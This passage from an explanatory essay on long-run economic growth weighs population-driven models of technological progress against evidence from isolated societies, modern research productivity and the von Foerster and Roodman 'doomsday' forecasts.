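In their full model, which also includes capital and lets land become less important after 1760, productivity did not grow before 1600. It grew by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The starting date is uncertain. In the simple version, there is a 59 percent probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent probability that it began before 1680.

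The result supports a break in growth, though one that came two centuries before the factories. However, the method allows only one change in the growth rate between 1550 and 1800 and another in 1810, so even a smooth acceleration would appear as two steps. Growth may have risen more smoothly within the second period, since in the simple version productivity grew by 3.2 percent a decade until 1640, 4.2 percent until 1680 and 4.5 percent after that.

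The estimate of zero growth in England before 1600 doesn't refute Kremer either. His world population figures imply that productivity rose by about 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, which Bouscasse and colleagues say is well within their margin of error. The same rough calculation for 1600 to 1800 gives 1.8 percent a decade, close to their estimate for England. The English record therefore confirms that growth was much faster after 1600, but it isn't precise enough to show whether growth before then was very slow or zero.

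Other estimates for England differ widely. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's series, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow, steady growth in British income per person from 1270 onwards, with no late start. England could also use inventions made elsewhere, so even with a firm date for its break, we would not know when the world as a whole began to invent more.

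## Comparisons between isolated societies

Societies that had no contact with one another couldn't borrow each other's technology, so borrowing doesn't complicate comparisons between them. These comparisons also test population-driven models better than a world total does, because a trend that affects every society equally can't explain why some ended up with better technology than others.

### Kremer's five regions

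When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats this separation as a natural experiment. If each region started with the same technology and population density, regions with more land had more people, and on Kremer's theory they should have invented faster. If technology improved independently of population, land area should have made no difference.

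In 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, the ranking of the regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia was third, with a population of foragers, and Tasmania was fourth, lacking Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Flinders Island was last, its inhabitants having died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance that a random ranking of the four inhabited regions would match the ranking by land area is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

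Kremer also compared population densities with those his simple model predicts. Dividing the model's solution by land area T gives

1/d = 1/d₀ − g × T × t / (1 − α)

where d₀ is the density at the start and d the density t years later. Land area multiplies time, so a region with half the land needs twice as long to reach the same density. Kremer started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the strength of the population effect, g/(1 − α), to match the Old World in 1500.

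| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km², estimated | People per km², model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that density would hardly change in Australia and Tasmania, but its prediction for the Americas is far too low. The Americas have slightly less than half the Old World's land, so the model predicts that they would only have reached the density the Old World had around 4700 BC, before it had cities. Their actual density was more than six times the predicted one. Kremer's figure for the American population is also at the low end of published estimates, and a higher figure would widen the gap.

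The strength of the effect needed to match the Old World is also a problem. Each additional billion people must add 3.35 percentage points to annual growth, about six times the 0.52 points in Kremer's regression on world totals. At 0.52 points, density in the Old World would have risen only from 0.031 to 0.036 by 1500. At 3.35 points, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity about 73 years later. World population grew by about 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century.

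Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including too low an estimate of the population in 10,000 BC and the very limited contact across the Sahara. If he starts with 10 million people instead of 4 million and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2, which is much closer. But this change also shows how much the predictions depend on assumptions about a time for which the evidence is very poor, so the ranking of the regions is stronger evidence than the densities.

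### What else comes with land area

The 1 in 24 figure is evidence only against chance. Large landmasses differ from small ones in many ways besides population, and four or five cases are too few to separate the possible causes. A larger area is likely to contain more wild species that people can farm. Climate also varies, since more than half of Australia gets under 30 centimetres of rain a year, whereas most of Tasmania has relatively good conditions.

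The assumption of equal starting densities is also doubtful. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, cite a comparison of 167 indigenous societies in which rainfall, months of frost, land slope and habitat variety predicted how densely foragers lived. They argue that climate drove forager populations much more than technology did.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, as Collins (2011) notes in *More people, more ideas*. Kremer partly avoids this problem by ranking the regions by land area, which the sea determined. But this works only if land area affected technology solely through population.

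Ashraf and Galor found that better technology before 1500 made countries more densely populated but not significantly richer. They measured technology mainly by how long people there had been farming. Because some unknown cause might have produced both early farming and a dense population, they also used only the differences in starting date that they could predict from the number of native plants and animals suitable for domestication. Early farming still led to denser populations. Poor income data alone could explain why they found no significant effect on income, but the estimated effects were also only about a tenth as large as those on density. Changes over time followed the same pattern. Where technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1, population density rose more in the next thousand years, while income changed little.

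These results support the claim that technology raises population, and so support Kremer's use of population density as a sign of technology. They don't test the other half of the loop, in which population raises technology. They also give a reason to doubt Kremer's comparison, because native species could have given some regions a head start of thousands of years, regardless of how many people lived there.

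### Tasmania and the loss of skills

In Kremer's simple model, a small population invents slowly but never loses knowledge. Tasmania may be a counterexample. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea separated them from the mainland by about 200 kilometres. According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), their descendants probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing and fishing. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear across the island around the same time.

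The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains these losses by imperfect copying. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most learners do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the example for the next generation. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody will equal or surpass the old expert. The average change in skill per generation is

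change in skill = −a + b × (0.58 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another, a is how far a typical learner falls short, and b is how much learners' results vary. Skill declines if N is below e^(a/b − 0.58). For example, if a is eight times b, the minimum is about 1,700 people. A group of 4,000 would keep improving, but if isolation reduced it to 1,000, each generation would be less skilled than the last. A harder skill, for which a is nine times b, needs about 4,500 people. Small groups should therefore keep their simple skills and lose the difficult ones.

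As in Lee's model, population enters this formula as a logarithm, so its effect is much weaker than in Kremer's. Doubling N adds the same amount, 0.69 × b, to the change in skill, whether N is a thousand or a million. Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, that is not evidence that technological growth is strictly proportional to population.

Researchers dispute whether Tasmanians had unusually few tools. Henrich wrote that they had about 24 kinds, while mainland Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more. *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) traced this contrast to the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian list with a rough combined total for several mainland peoples. Counts that apply the same method to each people separately, and include only tools for getting food, show a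 much smaller difference.

| People | Tools for getting food | Total parts in those tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |

Tasmanians are at the low end of this range but are not exceptional. The three peoples with the fewest tools all lived on islands, as Henrich's theory predicts. But five cases are weak evidence, and islands also differ from the mainland in climate and food.

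The losses don't fit the model well either. Bone points are the only tools that Tasmanians definitely stopped making after the sea cut them off. Making one took a few simple steps, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues point out in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. On Henrich's theory, they should have lost those first. Henrich has a partial answer. He thinks people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, and sewing clothes may have been the difficult skill that disappeared. But Tasmanians may have stopped needing such clothes.

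The evidence about fishing is also unclear. One archaeologist argues that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich objects that seal bones continue to appear in the archaeological record long after fish bones disappear.

Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill when children learn only from a parent or when people copy whatever is most common. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people usually learn from their parents first and then copy others who do better. If learners copy the best person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the minimum population stays the same. This answers the theoretical objection well, but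 it doesn't explain why Tasmanians kept their canoes and lost their bone points.

### Toolkits of farmers and foragers

Several researchers have looked for the effect in larger samples by counting the tools people use to get food and the parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a baited crab trap may have sixteen. Larger populations might have more complex tools for some other reason, so a useful test must account for at least one rival explanation. The main one is the risk of running out of food, which gives people a reason to make specialised tools. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues found eight tests that met this standard by 2016, two of which used the same 20 forager groups.

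| Sample | Did population predict technology? |
|---|---|
| 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania | Yes, both the number of tools and the parts per tool |
| 40 farming and herding groups worldwide | Yes, both the number of tools and the total number of parts |
| 20 forager groups worldwide (two analyses) | No; risk of food shortage did, and in one analysis so did how often people moved |
| 49 forager groups worldwide | Not after allowing for risk and movement |
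| 85 forager groups in western North America | No; environmental risk did |
| Types of stone point in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | No; global temperature did |
| Fishing methods in central California, about 950 to 700 years ago | No; changing costs and benefits explained the change better |

The Oceanian result comes from *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010), which used islands because contact between groups is easier to assess there than on a continent. Read (2012) reanalysed data from Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic and disagreed, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. The study of 40 groups, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), is harder to dismiss because its sample is larger and more varied. In that study, population alone accounted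 for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the number of parts. Rainfall and temperature, used as proxies for the risk of food shortage, explained almost no additional variation.

Population therefore predicted technology in both samples of food producers and in none of the forager samples. One possible reason is that foragers learn from their neighbours. Henrich and colleagues argue that technology depends on the number of people who share information, which on a continent can be far larger than a single tribe. But the study of 40 farming and herding groups found an effect using the same kind of head count. Another possibility is that population matters only above some threshold. The largest group in the sample of 20 foragers had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming groups were much larger.

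Larger farming societies also tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who have more time to learn complex skills. Vaesen and colleagues treat this as a rival to Henrich's explanation, and neither study of food producers accounted for specialisation. This matters less for Kremer's theory, because specialisation is one way a larger population might become more inventive. A more serious problem for Kremer is that some of the correlation between population and technology may arise because technology raises population.

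### Experiments on group size

In a laboratory, researchers set the size of each group, so better tools can't have made a group larger. Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people in groups of 2 to 16 to design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups made better ones. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues taught people to edit images and tie knots, and skills survived better when learners had more people to learn from.

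*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports a different result from an experiment in which 543 students made paper planes. The students worked in chains of eight "generations", and each studied the planes of one, two or four people from the generation before. When students studied one person's planes, the final generation's planes flew 1.2 metres farther than the first generation's. When they studied two or four people's planes, distance did not detectably improve, even though the larger groups began with more variety and a better best plane.

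The difference probably arises because participants in the two earlier experiments knew how well each design had scored and could ignore the poor ones, whereas Fay and colleagues made participants look at every plane. Those who saw more planes copied them less accurately. A larger group therefore helps when people can tell who is best and learn mainly from that person. These experiments support Henrich's account of copying under those conditions, but because their groups had at most 16 people, they provide little evidence about how fast millions of people invent new things.

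### How strong the effect needs to be

The best evidence for a population effect comes from farming and herding societies. The effect is doubtful among foragers. It is plausible between continents, but hard to separate from the effects of climate and native species. None of these studies measures how many inventions a society makes in a year, which is what the exponent ψ in the research equation describes. They therefore do not directly support Kremer's view that ψ is about 1 or more.

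Population size can have a real effect on invention that is still too weak to make growth accelerate. In Kremer's general model with φ at 0, for example, growth accelerates only if ψ is above one third when land has a weight of one third, or above one tenth when land has a weight of one tenth. Toolkit counts can't show whether ψ exceeds these thresholds, because a toolkit contains inventions that people have kept over many generations, including borrowed ones.

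Comparisons between isolated societies also cannot measure how strongly population affects technological progress in the modern world. The largest population in Kremer's comparison is the Old World's, at 407 million in 1500. Since then, inventions have been able to spread between continents, so no comparably isolated population of modern size exists.

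## The record since 1800: smaller families and steady growth

For most of history, extra output went to supporting a larger population, but over the last two centuries this gradually stopped. According to the United Nations, the average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s, 2.47 in the late 2010s and 2.25 in 2024. World population growth peaked in the 1960s. Meanwhile, income per person in the leading economies kept rising by about 2 percent a year, as it had for some 150 years. Population-driven models therefore have to explain why richer people had fewer children, and why income growth then neither kept accelerating nor faded away.

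By the United Nations' count, world fertility is still slightly above the replacement rate, but many countries are well below it. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) cites 2019 figures of 1.3 children per woman in Italy and Spain, 1.4 in Japan, 1.7 in both China and rich countries as a group, and 1.8 in the United States.

### Whether the models survive the fall in births

Kremer's simple model does not fit recent population growth. With 8.25 billion people, the line he fitted to historical data implies growth of 4.3 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 0.8 percent. The gap was less obvious in 1993 because his data ended in 1990. For the 1980s, the line implies 2.3 percent, and the actual rate was 1.8 percent. Kremer found little statistical evidence that the relationship had changed in 1970 when he gave longer periods more weight, although he did find evidence of a change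 when he weighted all periods equally. He still thought this shortfall differed from earlier ones because it was caused by rising income rather than war, plague or tyranny.

Kremer's fuller model, in which population growth falls once income is high enough, does match the decline. But he chose that assumption after the decline had begun, using studies that documented it, so the match is not a successful prediction. The model does explain why the world became rich enough for births to fall: technological progress sped up until population growth could no longer keep pace with it.

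The model fits the timing less well. It treats the world as one population with one income level, but English birth rates began to fall in the 1870s, almost a century before world population growth peaked. Income also predicts family size imperfectly. China's fertility matched the high-income average although China was much poorer. Government limits on family size help explain this, but fertility has fallen steeply in India too. An explanation based on schooling, like Galor and Weil's, fits these cases better than one based on income alone, because poor countries can build schools before they become rich.

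Davidson thinks the end of acceleration supports the theory. Once population stopped rising with output, the returns to equipment and technology alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating, so acceleration should have ended soon after about 1880, as it did in the leading economies. This does favor the theory, but it is a single event that was already known. The argument also doesn't explain why growth then stayed near 2 percent.

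### How steady growth has been

A chart in Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* shows American income per person staying close to a line that rises 2.0 percent a year from the late nineteenth century onward. Roodman puts the average since 1820 at 1.7 percent. Davidson considers the Great Depression the only real exception to the American trend but finds the pattern less striking in England and Western Europe, so part of the puzzle may be specific to the United States.

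Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. In semi-endogenous growth theory, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers. If that number had grown only as fast as the American population, income growth should eventually have fallen by about three quarters, from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, but it did not.

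The older assumption that φ equals 1, under which more researchers produce faster growth, errs in the opposite direction by predicting too much growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* that the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has risen 3.4-fold since 1981. If growth had risen in proportion, it should have gone from 2 percent to nearly 7 percent. Kremer thought φ might still be 1 if temporary misfortunes or errors in measuring technology had hidden the acceleration, but they would have had to hide a very large increase.

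Semi-endogenous theory explains steady growth by two offsetting trends. The world has many more researchers, but each of them raises technology by a smaller percentage. To check this, economists need to measure what researchers achieve.

### Measuring whether ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

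For the American economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology by total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantities of labor and equipment do not explain. It calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wage of skilled workers, so that a rise in salaries is not counted as a rise in research. The data begin in 1930, so they cover only about half of the period of steady growth.

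With ψ set to 1, the research equation turns these measurements into an estimate of φ:

1 − φ = (yearly percentage fall in research productivity) / (yearly percentage growth of technology)

Their main estimate for the whole economy is a φ of about −2.1. Each time technology doubles, maintaining the same percentage growth takes almost nine times as many researchers (2^3.1). The estimate depends somewhat on which wage they divide research spending by. If they use average income per person, research productivity falls by 4.4 percent a year, halving every 16 years, and φ is −1.6. John Fernald and Charles Jones reached about the same value in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), where research effort grows by 4.2 percent a year and technology by 1.61 percent.

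Bloom and colleagues also studied particular products. The next table uses a version in which they assume researchers' wages rose by an extra 1 percent a year.

| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | −1.5 |
| Transistors on a computer chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.8 |
| American agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | −0.6 |
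| Corn yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −8.9% and −5.2% | −5.4 and −2.8 |
| Cotton yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −2.4% and +2.3% | −0.8 and 2.7 |

A rapid fall in research productivity does not always mean a low φ, because φ depends on how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but there have been so many doublings since then that research became only slightly harder with each one. Research productivity fell more slowly in the whole economy, but the economy also progressed far less, so its φ is much lower.

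The decline is also less uniform than the averages suggest. One of the two measures for cotton shows an improvement. In drug research, the number of new medicines per researcher fell to one-eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then rose to one-fifth of that level by 2014.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. When φ is zero, that percentage falls even though each researcher still adds the same absolute amount. The objection is therefore stronger for chips, where φ is positive and each researcher adds more transistors in absolute terms than before, than for the whole economy, where φ is well below zero and each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

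Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from economic growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. The method can also fit any set of data, because φ takes whatever value makes the equation hold.

Fort and colleagues counted ideas separately, by linking patents to census records for all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell among publicly listed firms but rose among firms as a whole. Counts that include only breakthrough patents, or that weight patents by how often other firms cite them, rose too. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster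 also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. However, the part of firms' growth unrelated to their own patents declined.

Patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas may matter more and may have become harder to find. Their results still weaken the case for reading φ as a fact about discovery. They suggest, among other possibilities, that firms now gain less from one another's ideas. If so, growth per researcher could fall even though invention was as easy as ever, and a change in competition or regulation might reverse the fall. For someone predicting growth from the number of researchers, the decline is real under either explanation, but the explanations differ on whether it must continue as technology advances.

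### What the modern estimates imply about the distant past

The modern data can't separate φ from ψ very well. Jones reports that ψ = 1 with φ = −2 and ψ = 3/4 with φ = −1 fit about equally well, because ψ/(1 − φ) is roughly one third in both cases. This ratio is the long-run percentage increase in technology from a 1 percent increase in the number of researchers.

Kremer's exponents, ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, give a ratio of 2, which is six times as high. He assumed that the number of researchers grew by 1 percent a year, in line with population, but measured research effort grew by about 4 percent. His use of the same exponents for past and present therefore conflicts with later evidence on research.

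The loop may survive with different exponents. If the ratio was also one third in the past, then 1 − φ equals 3ψ, and the formula for the scale exponent becomes

B = ψ × (1 − 3 × weight of land)

If land has a weight of one third, B is zero whatever the value of ψ, and population grows exponentially. If the weight is one tenth, B is 0.7 × ψ, so growth accelerates. The population growth rate is then strictly proportional to population if ψ is about 1.4. The modern estimates therefore fit ten thousand years of acceleration only if land's weight was much less than one third or invention used to work differently.

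### Why growth stayed near 2 percent

With a ratio of one third and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, technology can grow by only about a third of a percent a year in the long run. Actual growth has been several times faster because, according to Jones, schooling increased, a larger share of people went into research, and people and capital were better matched to the work they do best. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* attributes 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth since the 1950s to such temporary sources. That leaves 0.3 points, or 15 percent of the total, for population growth, whose share Jones puts at around 20 percent.

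These sources of growth are temporary because they have limits. If 1 percent of workers did research and that share grew by 3 percent a year, everyone would be a researcher after about 155 years. People can't spend ever more of their lives at school, either. When these shares stop rising, growth should gradually fall towards the rate that population growth alone can support.

This accounting also helps explain how economic growth stayed steady while American population growth fell. Americans can use inventions from Europe and Asia, so their growth depends on the number of people looking for ideas in all the countries that share them. The number of researchers in the OECD, China and Russia together rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3 percent a year.

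The theory does not fully explain why growth was so constant, however. When φ is well below 1, technology growth tends towards a fixed fraction of the growth rate of research effort. Steady technology growth therefore requires research effort to grow steadily, by about 4 percent a year, and the theory does not explain why governments and companies increased it at that pace for eighty years.

Roodman suggests that constant growth may not be a law. When every input in his model can grow with output, steady growth almost never occurs, and economists whose models produce it have usually assumed it. Jones's assumption of steady population growth has a basis in biology, but it is hard to reconcile with the fourfold fall in American population growth. Roodman therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary pause in acceleration or the beginning of a slowdown.

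The offsetting trends are the best supported of these explanations, since economists can observe both the rise in research effort and the fall in growth per researcher. But if that explanation is right, 150 years of steady growth is weak evidence that growth will stay steady for another 150. Growth could slow as schooling and research shares level off. It could also hold up for some time if more potential researchers get the chance to do research. Jones thinks that poverty in China and India, and barriers to women inventors, kept many talented people out of research.

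### If the population shrinks

Most growth models assume that population is constant or rising. Jones asks what happens if it falls at a constant rate η (eta) and only people can do research. In the notation used here, technology approaches a ceiling:

final level of A = A₀ × [1 + (1 − φ) × g₀ / (ψ × η)]^(1/(1 − φ))

where A₀ is the present level of technology and g₀ its present growth rate. Income per person reaches a ceiling as well, because this model has no land and income rises in proportion to technology.

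The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If population falls by 1 percent a year and research falls with it, all future generations together will do as much research as today's population would do in 100 years. A constant population, even a small one, would not face this limit because it would keep doing research at the same rate.

The next table gives the final level of income as a multiple of today's, if income is now growing by 1 percent a year.

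| Yearly fall in population | φ = −2, ψ = 1 | φ = −1, ψ = 3/4 | φ = 1, ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last column comes from a separate formula, A₀ × e^(g₀/η), because the general one does not work when φ is exactly 1. Even under that optimistic assumption, growth ends. With the exponents that fit modern data and a population that falls by 1 percent a year, people end up only 60 to 90 percent richer than today. They would be halfway to that limit in about 50 to 75 years. After 500 years, the population would be about 55 million. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

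Jones thinks that having more land and equipment per person would do little to make a smaller population richer. Equipment wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, much faster than populations shrink, so people would have to keep replacing it, and the amount per person would not keep rising. Land does not wear out, but it is of limited use without people. Jones doubts that a Robinson Crusoe with the whole Earth to herself would have an extremely high income.

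In Jones's model, a child who grows up to invent something benefits everybody, but parents consider only the benefit to their own family. A government that counted the inventions would therefore want larger families than parents choose. As the population shrinks, though, the flow of new ideas becomes tiny compared with the existing stock, so an additional person adds almost nothing to other people's income. If the government waits beyond some point, even weighing all the benefits would lead it to let the population go on shrinking.

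The prediction assumes that the population never stops falling, but it could. Groups with large families could make up a growing share of the population. Jones mentions Israel's ultraorthodox community, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Other economists suggest that fertility could recover as women's status improves, or that a continuing move to cities, where people may invent more, could delay the slowdown. None of these is certain, and low fertility has already lasted for decades in much of the rich world.

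## Forecasts made by extending the historical trend

Most researchers who fitted curves to world population and output wanted to explain the past, but a few have extended their curves into the future. Von Foerster predicted that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Two other forecasts are of world output, mostly over the rest of this century.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a standard equation in biology, in which a population grows more slowly as it becomes more crowded. The equation works well for fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for the same food. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different because they can communicate. People can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be more effective. They therefore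 let the growth rate rise with population N:

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants, and 1/k is the scale exponent B. The solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant, t is the date and t₀ is the date at which population becomes infinite. They called t₀ "doomsday".

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" uses 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another source. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87. Because k is almost 1, B is too, as in Kremer's simple model, published 33 years later. Population is then roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀.

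The formula typically missed their 24 estimates by about 7 percent, but it fits newer estimates of ancient population less well. It gives 95 million people for AD 1, whereas Kremer lists 170 million.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke and that the paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. One of the paper's other jokes extends the formula backwards to date the first human being to 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it.

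The next table compares the formula with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and United Nations figures after that. Each growth rate is the average for the following ten years.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
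| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| October 2025 | 167 | 8.25 | – | – |

For three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. The website of the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby lists later articles about the forecast, including one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), an article on the news site bdnews24, the equation did better than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

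This success was partly luck. In the 1980s, population was already growing much more slowly than the formula predicted, but it had started above the curve, so the curve took more than a decade to catch up. The failure became visible in the population totals in about 1993, several years after it was visible in the growth rates.

The margin of error extends to the spring of 2032, so the period it covers has not yet ended. But even with doomsday in 2032, the formula would give about 28 billion people for late 2025, more than three times the actual number. The margin measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine t₀ if the formula is right, and does not allow for population ceasing to follow the formula.

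### Why population left the curve

Population fell below the projected curve because births fell, not because of famine, disease or lack of space. Von Foerster and his colleagues were right that technology would keep feeding people, and they expected it to do so for at least three more generations. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

Cohen's criticism that von Foerster overlooked people's choices about family size is true of the equation but not of the whole paper. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that this would mean halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. The world's birth rate has since fallen by roughly the amount they recommended, to slightly less than half its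 1960 level.

In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) describes a letter he found in von Foerster's papers, in which a woman in Nova Scotia anticipated this outcome. She had read about the forecast, and wrote in November 1960 that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. She said they had no real choice, because doctors gave them unreliable birth control and the law did not let them end a pregnancy. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

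Scholars still disagree about how seriously to take the forecast. In October 2026, *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran a short article by the economist Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026) writes that Birchenall credits the paper with a new kind of model and early successes, and describes its eventual failure, but overlooks its humour. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, whose aim was partly to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself. MacEachern adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly explained the trick.

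The paper's subtitle supports Rocha, since it predicts infinite population only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. On that reading, the fall in births did not refute the paper, but it is evidence against treating a good fit over two thousand years as enough reason to expect the next sixty-six to follow the same curve.

### Roodman's date for infinite output

Roodman made a similar calculation for gross world product (GWP). He presents it as an outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An outside view of a project is based on how similar cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the project's details. For the world economy, Roodman thinks a reasonable inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will have less catching up to do. His outside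 view comes from the equation with random shocks that he fitted to GWP since 10,000 BC.

Starting from GWP in 2019, the equation gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range from 2031 to 2063. It also gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. Roodman posted the paper on arXiv in May 2026 but wrote it in June 2020, so the forecast does not use newer data.

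On the smooth version of this path, GWP rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Its growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047. This gives 6.5 percent in 2019 and 9 percent by the end of 2026, but actual growth has been far slower.

The date depends heavily on this gap. In hyperbolic growth, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × current growth rate). If we keep Roodman's B of 0.55 but start from the 3.5 percent a year that the world economy actually averaged between 2010 and 2019, the date moves from 2047 to about 2071. With the B of 0.43 that he estimated from annual data, it moves to about 2085. These figures leave out the random shocks, but they show that the date can shift by decades even if growth is still hyperbolic.

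The probability of 1 in 10^69 assumes that the equation has the right form. According to a footnote in Roodman's less technical account, the simulations allow for random events and imprecise estimates of the equation's parameters, but not for an error in the equation itself. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the equation no longer holds, and that growth would then probably stay moderate, should put the chance of no explosion at more than 5 percent.

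Roodman does not believe in the infinity either. Innovations take time to spread, and production needs energy and materials, so a real economy could at most become very large. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks the economy could also collapse. To illustrate this, he added natural resources to his larger model, where sunlight slowly renews them and production uses them up. In the simulation, the extra resources make the economic explosion happen a thousand years earlier. The explosion then exhausts them and output plunges.

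He hopes this is unrealistic, because people can respond to shortages, for example by changing their sources of energy, whereas the model's parameters never change. He concludes that growth could speed up greatly or go into reverse. This conclusion is easier to defend than the 2047 date but much harder to test, because almost any large change in growth would be consistent with it.

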